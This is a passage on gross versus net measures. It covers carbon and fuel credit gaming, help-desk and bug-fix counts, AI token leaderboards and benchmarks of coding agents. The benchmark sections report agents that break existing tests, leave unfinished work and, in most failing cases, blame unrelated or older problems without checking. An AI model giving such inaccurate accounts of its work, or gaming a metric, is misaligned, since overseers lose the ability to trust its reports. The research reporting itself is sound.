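Some factories earned credits for extra waste, but the programme as a whole may still have issued about the right number if other factories received too few. A factory that would have released 70 tonnes of HFC-23 without the programme might make 100, destroy it all and receive credits for 100, which is 30 too many. Another factory might have released 120 tonnes without the programme. If its cap is 100, it destroys 120 tonnes and receives credits for 100, so it gets no credit for 20 tonnes of real reductions.

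Munnings and colleagues compared these two errors at 11 factories in China and one in Mexico for the years 2006 to 2013. They used three projections of what the factories would have released without credits. The table gives their results, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the rules as they most likely operated. The credits issued covered 41,527 tonnes in every case.

| Projected emissions without credits | Over-credited | Under-credited | Net increase in emissions |
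|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues consider the near-zero result in the middle row the most likely. It depends on a growth rate that one expert suggested, with emissions rising 4.6 percent a year until 2008 and then staying level. The low projection assumes that factories would gradually have installed furnaces without being paid, although the researchers know of none in developing countries that did so outside the CDM. The high projection nearly triples emissions between 2002 and 2013 by applying a growth rate for developing countries as a whole, including new factories, to existing factories.

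The factories' waste ratios averaged 3.2 percent in 2002, before their owners knew about the programme. This supports Munnings and colleagues, because the ratios were already high before credits could have influenced them. But at least one factory could do much better, since it ran at 1.1 percent during a period when waste earned nothing. If the other factories would eventually have improved similarly, the projections overstate what they would have released.

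The two sets of findings are compatible. Schneider's evidence concerns the incentive at the margin, where a factory gained by keeping its waste up to the cap. Over- and under-crediting nearly cancelled out in total, but a programme can issue the right number of credits overall and still reward the wrong behaviour. The near-zero balance is also weak evidence about other schemes, because it depended on caps that limited credits and on destruction being so cheap that factories joined anyway.

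### Russia removes the caps

The Russian government let projects operate without the caps. Joint Implementation, another Kyoto mechanism, covered industrialised countries and let the host country approve projects and issue credits itself. Two Russian chemical sites, in Perm and Kirovo-Chepetsk, made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas used in electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes as waste during production, and destroying a tonne of it earned 23,900 credits.

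Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that two of the three projects at these sites began in 2008 under the CDM's rules, including the caps. In June 2011, when credits were selling for more than €10, these two projects changed the calculation and dropped the caps, retroactively to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste of both gases rose abruptly to levels never before reached or predicted at either site, and stayed high. Most of the increase came from higher waste ratios rather than higher output, so growing demand for the products doesn't explain it.

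The third project, which covered SF6 at Perm, never had caps. Schneider and Kollmuss separately analyzed all three projects and estimated the excess at 28 to 33 million credits. That is 66 to 79 percent of the credits issued for periods without caps, which implies that about 42 million were issued for those periods.

This evidence is stronger than that from the two uncredited periods under the CDM, because it covers two gases at two sites and the waste rose when the rule changed. It still doesn't show what the managers intended. Kollmuss told reporters that researchers "can not prove the fraud" and could only point to the timing, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*.

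The most widely quoted figure comes from the SF6 line at Perm. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* gives the line's waste ratio as 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, up from 2 percent before the plant could earn credits. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, dates the rise to after the plant started claiming credits. The plant's own figures support the years 2008 to 2010, because HaloPolymer Perm (2011) reported 1,669 tonnes of output and about 283 tonnes of waste for that period in its application for credits, which is 16.9 percent.

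The company applied in 2011 and claimed credits back to the start of 2008. The high ratio therefore came before the project's approval, but after the company decided in March 2007 to seek credits. If the credits caused the rise, they did so because the company expected to receive them.

HaloPolymer Perm says instead that the plant had always lost about 20 percent of its SF6. But it also says that nobody measured the waste before the project, so neither the 20 percent nor the 2 percent can come from direct measurements. The 20 percent figure can be roughly checked against Russia's national inventory, which reports 53 tonnes of SF6 emissions in 2007. At a 20 percent loss, the whole country would have produced at most 265 tonnes that year, yet Perm alone made 570 tonnes the next year. Either output more than doubled or at least one of these figures is wrong. The size of the increase is therefore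 less certain than the ratio of 16.9 percent, which is well supported.

HaloPolymer Perm had planned a single project for HFC-23 and SF6, but the CDM method required historical waste ratios, which the company had only for HFC-23. It therefore split off the SF6 project and used a simpler formula, multiplying the tonnes of SF6 it sent to the furnace by 23,900. This was a gross count, with no limit on the tonnes that could earn credits. At €10 per credit, one extra tonne of waste was worth €239,000. The company expected to spend 5.8 million rubles a year running the furnace project, or roughly €145,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

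The project's developer commissioned the auditor that accepted this baseline, and the auditor interviewed the plant by teleconference, according to Bureau Veritas Certification's *Determination of the SF6 destruction at JSC "HaloPolymer Perm"* (2011). Kollmuss and colleagues report that the same auditor did not object to reports from the other projects in which a plant had destroyed more HFC-23 than it made.

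Joint Implementation included a deduction that should have limited the damage. A country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, so issuing too many would force it to cut emissions elsewhere. Russia had far more allowances than it needed because its industry had shrunk after the fall of the Soviet Union. It could cancel some of them without cutting emissions, and buyers could use the excess credits to emit more.

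### One fuel, two sets of credits

A firm can also collect a second payment without making anything new. The United States requires refiners and importers of petroleum fuel to support renewable fuel, and they show compliance by handing in credits called Renewable Identification Numbers. Producers and importers of renewable fuel create these credits, and other companies can buy them separately from the fuel. Handing in a credit retires it, so nobody can use it again.

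In 2010, a train carrying biodiesel crossed the US-Canada border 24 times without unloading. LAist's *Biofuel-carrying train earns fraudulent carbon credits for crossing US-Canada border* (2013) reports that the crossings took 13 days. The trading company, Bioversal, used new credits as the fuel went back and forth and made several million dollars, according to Biofuels Digest's *Canadian company that made millions under EPA loophole under investigation for fraud*. The railway earned $2.6 million in shipping fees, the main visible cost of the trips. Imports minus exports would have been zero after each round trip.

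In 2011 NGL Crude Logistics, an American energy company, bought about 24 million gallons of biodiesel together with 35.7 million credits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa in *United States of America vs. NGL Crude Logistics, LLC* (2018). NGL sold the credits to other companies and sold the fuel to Western Dubuque Biodiesel, a producer in Iowa, as "feedstock", meaning raw material. Western Dubuque reprocessed it into about 24 million gallons of biodiesel and created some 36 million new credits. NGL bought back the fuel along with the new credits, then sold those credits too.

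NGL argued that the reprocessing was genuine work. It said both companies intended the new fuel to be of higher quality, and Western Dubuque had turned away some of its shipments. But a gallon of better biodiesel replaces no more petroleum than a gallon of the original did. The reprocessing may have raised the fuel's price, but it did not justify a second set of credits.

The rules already required a company that designates renewable fuel for any use other than as transport, heating or jet fuel to retire the credits attached to it. If NGL had done this when it designated the biodiesel as feedstock, the first set of credits would have been retired before Western Dubuque created the second. The court found that NGL had broken this rule, caused Western Dubuque to create invalid credits and passed those credits on.

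A rule that cancels credits works only if the regulator learns that the fuel has changed its use. Western Dubuque had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its biodiesel came from soybean oil, waste fats and cover crops. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *NGL Crude Logistics LLC Agrees to Pay $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the agency discovered the scheme through a tip from other companies in the programme, followed by an inspection. The climate effect was much smaller than in Russia. EPA's *NGL Crude Logistics, LLC Clean Air Act Settlement* (2018) estimates the excess emissions at about 151,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

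NGL agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and to buy and retire 36 million valid credits for about $10 million. Together, these cost NGL about 97 cents per invalid credit. Farm Progress (2016) reported that Western Dubuque had settled separately for $6 million in 2016. Under the earlier formula for undetected damage, the charge must be at least twice the profit to deter a firm that expects regulators to miss half of such schemes. The EPA based the penalty partly on what NGL could afford, and such a limit can keep a penalty below that level.

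## Tickets closed, bugs fixed and lines of code

Office workers can create work that they are then paid to do. A help desk records each request as a ticket. An employee who closes a ticket before solving the problem still adds one to the count of closures, and can add another when the customer calls back. Splitting one request into three tickets also turns one closure into three. The count doesn't measure whether the customer's problem was solved or whether the help desk caused it.

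### Closing a ticket without solving the problem

In *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)* (2009), the British management consultant John Seddon writes that staff in call centres with a time limit for each call often "close" a problem instead of solving it, so it comes back later. He also describes engineers, at a company he doesn't name, who earned points for each repair to a power or phone line. They concentrated on earning points, and the lines developed more faults. When managers gave each engineer an area to look after and all the data on its faults, the number of faults fell by about 40 percent. Seddon concludes that the old system had been creating work. But the redesign changed the engineers' territories and information as well as their targets, so the drop can't be attributed to the new targets alone.

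Automated systems can end a request without anyone knowing whether they resolved it. The British tax authority, HMRC, plays recorded messages that direct callers to its website. The National Audit Office's *HMRC* (2024) reports that a third of calls in the first eleven months of 2023–24 ended after such a message. HMRC could not tell whether those callers got what they needed. Of all callers who heard a message, 28 percent were satisfied, compared with 63 percent of those who spoke to an adviser. An AI support agent scored on conversations that end without a human stepping in would also get credit when callers gave up.

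Counts of activity can also grow when many people handle one person's needs. *Failure demand* (Walley, Found and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of eight people's records, covering between one and nine years each, which found 236 rounds of assessment, treatment and referral. A service paid per round would have been paid 236 times. A count of contacts can therefore differ greatly from a count of people helped. Some of the rounds presumably dealt with separate problems, though, and the figure doesn't show that anyone split cases to raise a count.

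A better measure for a help desk is the number of problems that stay solved for, say, a month, counting all tickets about the same problem as one. The manager should also deduct problems the team caused, without deducting any ticket twice. Suppose a team closes 100 tickets in a month. Customers reopen 20 of them, which remain unsolved at the end of the month, and 15 of the 100 came from the team's own faulty fixes earlier that month. Five tickets are in both groups, so the manager deducts 30 in total.

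| Cause of the ticket | Stayed closed | Reopened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own earlier fixes | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Anything else | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The team closed 70 tickets that stayed closed and that it had not caused. Subtracting 20 and 15 from 100 would give 65, which is too low because it removes the five shared tickets twice. If the manager didn't know the overlap, they could only work out that the number of useful closures was between 65 and 80.

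The customers' net gain is 65 fewer unsolved problems, because they would have had 85 without the team and have 20 with it. The ten problems that the team caused and then solved don't affect this result, but the five that it caused and didn't solve are new harm and reduce the 70 to 65. If the faulty fixes dated from an earlier month, that harm would belong in that month's figures.

Counting reopened tickets gives staff a reason to discourage complaints. Seddon found council managers who told staff to ask customers not to call back. A survey is harder to influence this way. HMRC asks customers whether they achieved everything they wanted that day. In 2023–24, 84 percent said yes overall, but only 71 percent of those who spoke to an adviser by phone did. But a customer who calls about a late refund and gets a clear explanation may say yes, even though a prompt refund would have made the call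 unnecessary.

### Failure demand

Seddon uses the term "failure demand" for requests that customers make only because an organisation left something undone or did it badly. The idea came from Dec Direct, which sold computer equipment by phone in the mid-1980s. Seddon and the company listened to incoming calls for three days and found that about half were complaints or questions about earlier orders, such as a wrong colour or a confusing bill.

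Seddon now puts failure demand at 20 to 60 percent of all demand in financial services, up to 80 percent in utilities, and up to 80 or 90 percent in councils and police forces. Apart from the three days at Dec Direct, the article gives no samples or method for these figures. Seddon's consultancy also sells redesigns meant to remove failure demand, so the figures need an independent check.

*Implementing failure demand reduction as part of a demand management strategy* describes such a check by one police force. Twelve officers in Gloucestershire re-examined 534 non-urgent incidents from two weeks in February 2017, listening to the original calls and following each case through the records. They found repeated or avoidable work in 168 incidents, or 32 percent. The incidents had needed 815 actions, and failures added another 353, so about 30 percent of all actions were avoidable. This is far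 below Seddon's range for the police, although it comes from one force and leaves out urgent incidents. It also leaves out calls that the control room never recorded as incidents, and the force later found that 19.5 percent of calls on its non-emergency lines were attempts to reach an officer or get an update.

HMRC's figures are closer to Seddon's. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC attributed 72 percent of calls in 2023–24 to failure demand, up from 65 percent in 2018–19. HM Treasury's *Revenue and Customs* (2025) gives 76 percent for 2024–25, but also says no data exist for 2021–22 or earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018–19 figure. HMRC's very broad definition includes customers' own mistakes, calls for reassurance, and questions the website could have answered. HMRC knows that at least 13 percent of all calls come from people chasing progress, but it can't break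 down the rest.

The share can rise even if the service hasn't got worse. Suppose 65 out of 100 calls result from failures. If ten of the other 35 callers start using the website instead, the share rises to 65 out of 90, or 72 percent. HMRC expects the share to keep rising as simple requests move online. To find out whether failures are becoming more common, a manager should compare the number of failure calls with the number of customers.

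In October 2008, the British government made a version of this measure compulsory by requiring councils to report "avoidable contact", which included repeat calls about jobs that staff had closed before finishing the work. Walley and colleagues write that some staff were reluctant to report it accurately. Seddon found one council that reported a suspiciously low 15 percent of contact as avoidable because its managers had classed failures as ordinary requests. The government dropped the measure in March 2010.

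The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC set a yearly target for reducing failure demand, with separate figures for HMRC's failures and customers' mistakes. Turner, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Could the concept of failure demand help improve the NHS?*, advise against targets in health care because failure demand has no agreed definition and staff could game the measure. Both positions are reasonable, but staff judged on the number of failures should not also decide which calls count as failures. Outside reviewers could classify a sample of calls, as the Gloucestershire officers did for past incidents, but this takes a lot of time.

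### Fixes that need fixing

A count of bugs fixed leaves out how serious each bug was, whether the fix worked and who introduced the bug. Microsoft TechNet's *Windows Confidential* describes weeks in which developers try to fix as many bugs as they can, regardless of priority. That may be a good way to clear a backlog of small bugs, but developers paid by the same count all year would have little reason to take on difficult ones.

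*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, the share was 39 percent. At the overall rates, a team that fixed 100 bugs would have at most 76 to 85 correct fixes.

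Yin and colleagues attribute the faulty fixes to ordinary mistakes, often made because developers and reviewers didn't know the code well enough. Developers who had never worked on the files involved wrote 27 percent of the incorrect fixes. That figure doesn't by itself show that developers new to a file are more likely to make mistakes, because they may also have written 27 percent of the correct fixes.

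One faulty fix can lead to several more. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which a developer repairs something that used to work and breaks something else, and the repair for that breaks a third thing. If the third fix holds, the gross count is three bugs fixed, but users are rid of only one problem they had at the start.

To deduct such bugs, a manager has to find the change that introduced each one. Software projects keep a history of commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code. The standard tracing method is called SZZ after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It first finds the commits that fixed bugs, usually by matching them with bug reports. It then takes the lines that each fix changed or deleted and looks up which earlier commit last changed them. Finally, it discards commits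 that are unlikely to have caused the bug, such as most of those made after someone reported it.

The method works best when the fix replaces a faulty line. If a program crashes because a developer forgot to check for an empty field, the fix adds a check, and there may be no old line to look up. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the Linux kernel, points out that SZZ also misses bugs when the mistake and the fix are in different files. The filters can also discard the right commit, for example if it served several purposes.

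Testing the method requires knowing which commit caused each bug. Researchers who judge the results by hand can be wrong about code they didn't write, so *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) uses fixes in which the developers themselves named the commit at fault. Linux developers have kept a log of such fixes since 2013, and The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) counts 90,760 fixes in it. These records are probably more accurate than an algorithm's guesses, but developers might be less willing to name the commit at fault if doing so cost them or a colleague money.

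Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SZZBench* that an overall accuracy score can't show why a tracing tool fails, because real projects mix many difficulties. They built 279 artificial histories with known answers and compared each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always blaming the second commit. A correct answer is weak evidence of skill if one of these rules would also have given it. Until tracing is more reliable, a manager who docks pay for each traced bug will penalize some developers wrongly and miss other bugs. A safer net measure for a whole team is the number of failures users run into after a release, weighted by severity and relative to how much people use the program.

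### Paying for each bug

In a *Dilbert* cartoon, a manager offers a bonus for every bug fixed, and a programmer goes off to write bugs he can fix so that he can buy a minivan. A reader of The Daily WTF quotes a similar story from *The Dilbert Principle*, a 1990s book by the same cartoonist. A company paid testers $20 for each bug they found and programmers $20 for each one they fixed. It reconsidered the scheme after one employee made $1,700 in the first week, which is the payment for 85 bugs found or fixed.

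There is little evidence beyond Dilbert. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008) describes a Californian warehousing and transport company that paid $10 each to the tester and the programmer for every bug found and fixed. A week later, testers and programmers were trading bugs. The article gives the programmer's first name but doesn't name the company, and the story is similar enough to the joke to raise doubts about whether it happened. In a 1998 mailing-list message, a contributor called blair quotes another member's account of a consulting firm that paid year-end bonuses for documenting and fixing bugs in its own programs. The following year, the number of recorded bugs rose about tenfold. The staff may have planted bugs, but they may also have started recording small faults they used to fix without comment.

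None of these accounts includes records that anyone could check, so the evidence is much weaker than for the Russian chemical plants. The incentive is still clear. A programmer can plant a typing error in a minute and fix it in another, and a tester who knows where it is can find it at once. Software companies that pay outside security researchers for bugs mostly avoid the problem, since the researchers don't write the code, although an employee could still tip off a friend.

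Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, tried reversing the payment. Microsoft's *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009) describes how Chen personally paid testers for each bug they found in Chen's own code, once Chen had fixed it. Planting a bug would then have cost Chen money. Chen acknowledges that there was still a temptation to mark a real bug as invalid to avoid paying for it. If larger sums were involved, an independent person would have to decide which bugs were real.

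### Minus 2,000 lines

In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project began asking programmers to fill in a weekly form with the number of lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of QuickDraw, the software that drew the computer's graphics, using a simpler and more general method. The new version ran almost six times faster and was about 2,000 lines shorter, so Atkinson wrote −2000 on the form. A few weeks later, the managers stopped asking him to fill it in, according to the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*. The story comes from Andy Hertzfeld, a colleague at Apple, who wasn't sure how the managers had reacted to the number. MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote* (2012) includes his longer version.

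A gross count of lines would have credited Atkinson with every line of the new version and deducted nothing for the longer code it replaced. The net count he reported is worse, because it records an excellent week as a large loss. Rewarding shorter programs doesn't work either, since a programmer could then earn credit by deleting safety checks or useful features.

Subtracting deleted lines from added ones doesn't help, because the number of lines is a poor state score. An owner wants more clean squares on a floor, but nobody wants more lines of code for their own sake, and a colleague may later have to read and repair each one. A good net measure of Atkinson's week would have been the change in what the software could do and how fast it did it. That includes the sixfold gain in speed, which the form had no space for.

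### Counting AI-assisted work

Companies have revived these counts to track their use of AI. In April 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that well over 30 percent of the code its engineers submitted involved accepted AI suggestions. The same month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. The two figures aren't comparable, because Pichai was describing new code and Nadella existing code. Neither measures the code's quality, and an engineer can raise the AI share by accepting a long suggestion where a short one would do.

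Some teams also count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues usually review before merging them into the shared code. This count has the same weakness as a ticket count, since a developer can split one change into five requests. If one request breaks something and a second undoes the first, the total rises by two but the program is the same as before.

The best-documented inflation involves tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A token count measures what a company spends on AI, not what it gets in return. Early in 2026, a Meta employee independently built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, April 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that employees used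 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each, and that some left AI agents running for hours just to raise their numbers.

Similar reports came from Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, according to a Financial Times story that Fortune (2026) summarised in May. A Microsoft engineer admitted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* to inflating token use. The engineer worried about appearing to use too little AI on dashboards tracking tokens and the share of code written by AI, and wasn't trying to top the rankings.

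These employees didn't have to undo anything to raise their counts, and their employers paid for the tokens. The worker's cost in the earlier inequality was therefore close to zero, so even a slight gain in reputation made the extra use worthwhile. The evidence is better than for bug bounties because it includes an admission and concerns named companies. But most of it comes from anonymous employees, and none of these reports gives the share of the total that was padding. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, considers the reports about Meta and Uber overstated and blames poor incentives that it didn't find at other organisations.

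By June 2026 Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' use of AI, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) attributes these changes to costs that had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Amazon employees apparently kept padding their AI use after the leaderboard was gone, because the company was still warning them against it in late October, according to WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026).

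Spending limits reduce the waste but don't measure the value of the work, since an engineer who stays under a limit may have used AI well or hardly at all. Scott Wu, the head of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, told Fortune (2026) in July that companies should rank engineers by output instead of tokens. This is sensible if output means working software that customers use, but engineers can inflate counts of lines written or pull requests merged too, and an AI agent makes this much easier.

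## Coding agents that break what already worked

Tests measure a coding agent's output more directly than lines of code or merged pull requests do. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. Researchers score a change with two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested fix or feature, so they fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass on the new code. If one of these fails after the change, programmers call it a regression.

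The number of fail-to-pass tests that now pass is a gross count of improvements. Subtracting the regressions gives the net change, which can be very different because most programs have far more behaviour to preserve than to add. Tasks in *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) have on average about 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. If an agent gets all 17 working but breaks 0.5% of the pass-to-pass tests, or about 31, then 14 fewer tests pass than before it started.

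### One task at a time

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of coding agents, contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a request and the project's code, and it solves the task only if every associated test passes. These tests include at least one "fail-to-pass" test, which the original code fails, and typically about 51 tests of existing behaviour. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks. Agents now solve more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, according to *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

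This rule is stricter than subtracting regressions from repairs, because one regression cancels any number of repairs. An agent also gets no extra credit for adding a bug and then removing it, because the developers' change determines which tests count as fail-to-pass.

An all-or-nothing score hides partial damage, because an agent gets zero whether it submits nothing, does half the job or breaks the program. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested a small open model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote patches (sets of code changes) for 86 tasks and solved 31. The patches caused 562 regressions, an average of 6.5 each, and one patch broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests for its task. All of the regressions came from patches that failed to fix the reported issue and would have scored zero anyway, so the damage did not affect the score.

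The rule also hides damage that builds up. After each task, the researchers discard the agent's code and start the next task from the developers' version. In a real project, the next task starts from whatever the agent left behind.

### Repairs and damage in one score

SWE-Milestone keeps the agent's code from one task to the next. It has 98 "milestones", each a coherent piece of development work, from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. Some milestones depend on others, and an agent can start one only after finishing those it depends on. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues calculate

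recall = fixed / required

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is the number of those that now pass, and "broken" is the number of regressions. The score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers it averages, so an agent scores well only if both are high. The table applies the formula to a milestone with 17 required tests.

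| Tests fixed | Tests broken | Net change | Solved under SWE-bench's rule | SWE-Milestone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | +17 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 17 | 1 | +16 | No | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0 | +9 | No | 0.69 |
| 17 | 31 | −14 | No | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

Unlike SWE-bench's rule, the score distinguishes small failures from large ones. But it never falls below zero, so an agent that makes the program worse can outscore one that changes nothing. The score is useful for comparing agents, but an owner deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know the net change.

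Deng and colleagues tested 12 models in 15 pairings with agent software. Scores exceeded 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but when agents had to build on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. No pairing fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones.

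In Anthropic's agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 56.3% and a precision of 37.8%. That precision corresponds to roughly five tests broken for every three fixed, although an average of ratios can't give exact totals. As the projects went on, agents kept completing new features at a nearly steady rate, while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues traced failing tests from one milestone to the next and found that a growing share of the failures in later stages were inherited from earlier work, so the levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that agents kept breaking new things.

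### Months of maintenance

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores the condition of the program throughout the work. Each of its 100 tasks pairs a version of a Python project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The published release now has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026). An "architect" agent studies the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

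Let *n* be the number of tests that pass after a given round, *n*₀ the number at the start and *n*\* the number in the later version. The score for that round is

*a* = (*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀) if *n* is at least *n*₀

*a* = (*n* − *n*₀) / *n*₀ if *n* is lower

The final result, called EvoScore, averages these over all N rounds, with a weight γ of at least 1 that makes later rounds count more:

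EvoScore = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where *a*ₙ is the last round's score

A programmer that breaks a test in round 3 and repairs it in round 5 loses credit for the rounds in between, just as a vacuum cleaner that earns a point per clean square per time step loses points while a square is dirty. Under a gross count of requirements met, the programmer would earn credit for the repair, because the architect can turn the new failure into a requirement.

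However, the formula scales gains and losses very differently. In a program with 6,218 passing tests and 17 still to fix, fixing all 17 scores 1, but breaking 17 passing tests scores only −0.003. An agent that alternated between these two outcomes would average about 0.5 with equal weights, although its average net change would be zero. Chen and colleagues chose this scaling to keep scores between −1 and 1, but it makes damage to a well-tested program look tiny.

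They therefore also report how often a model got through a whole task without a regression. Most of the 20 models managed this in fewer than 25% of tasks, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. This standard is hard to meet over many rounds. If rounds were independent, a model that broke something in 7% of them would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time.

It is less clear whether agents break working code more often as a task goes on. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, close to an even split.

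### Agents that extend their own programs

Both of these benchmarks begin with code that people designed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start from scratch and then build on their own designs. Each of the 36 problems asks for a program and then extends the request several times, giving 196 checkpoints in all. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files, and later checkpoints add other languages and new kinds of search. The agent sees a description of the required behaviour but never the tests.

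None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if tests from earlier checkpoints are left out. So at least one test from an earlier checkpoint failed at nearly half of the checkpoints where the new behaviour worked.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function has a mass of

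complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and five functions of 20 lines with a complexity of 4. The masses are 200 for the large function and about 89 for the other five together, so erosion is 200/289, or 0.69.

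That is close to the agents' average of 0.68, while 473 Python projects on GitHub averaged 0.34. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the GitHub projects. These trends are only roughly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may change only a few lines. Agents told to avoid bloated code started with better code, but it still tended to deteriorate. For GPT-5.5, these instructions also lowered the share of checkpoints passed from 14.8% to 9.2%.

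### Errors that agents don't notice

FeatureArc follows a single feature as it grows over 2 to 10 stages. Its 73 tasks come from 53 projects, and the 10 agents include the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent keeps the same session and code throughout, and nobody tells it whether a stage has failed. On average, agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages, and 49.3% of its finished features worked.

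Much of that drop would occur even if errors never spread. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time, and a task has 3.6 stages on average. At those rates, one would expect about 0.627 × 0.701²·⁶, or 25%, of features to pass every stage.

Agents' results after a failure are better evidence that errors spread. Agents got the new behaviour working in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Hard tasks don't explain the gap, because it remains when Wang and colleagues compare agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%). Weaker agents may account for some of the gap, but it also appears within each agent's own results.

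In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Wang and colleagues had three language models judge this from records of the agents' work, and a human reviewer agreed with 56 of the 60 judgments checked. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where they noticed one, so detection was a larger problem than repair.

The new behaviour worked in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agents' own tests passing, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When a final test failed, the agent blamed an unrelated or older problem in 321 of 367 cases, but it had run the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of those.

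Breaking existing behaviour was much rarer. Among runs that ended with the whole feature working, only 3.3% had damaged something outside it. Most inherited errors were therefore parts of the feature that had never worked, which suggests that unfinished work is a bigger problem for agents than undoing good work.

### Does an agent's code make the next task harder?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own. Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs of runs.

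Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. If all tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a gap of 14.0 points. The larger gap came from tests that were failing before the agent began. In 68% of cases, the agent's earlier code failed at least one earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with all tests passing.

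Many of these failures also came from unfinished work. Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, and an unsolved task leaves its tests failing even if the agent broke nothing. Pan and colleagues did not ask agents to go back and fix these failures, so part of the 14-point gap comes from how they define success. But the old failures also made new work harder. Judged on the new task alone, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from code with old failures than when they started from the developers' code.

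When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents succeeded in 56.6% of cases when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from failing tests, not from code that is hard to build on.

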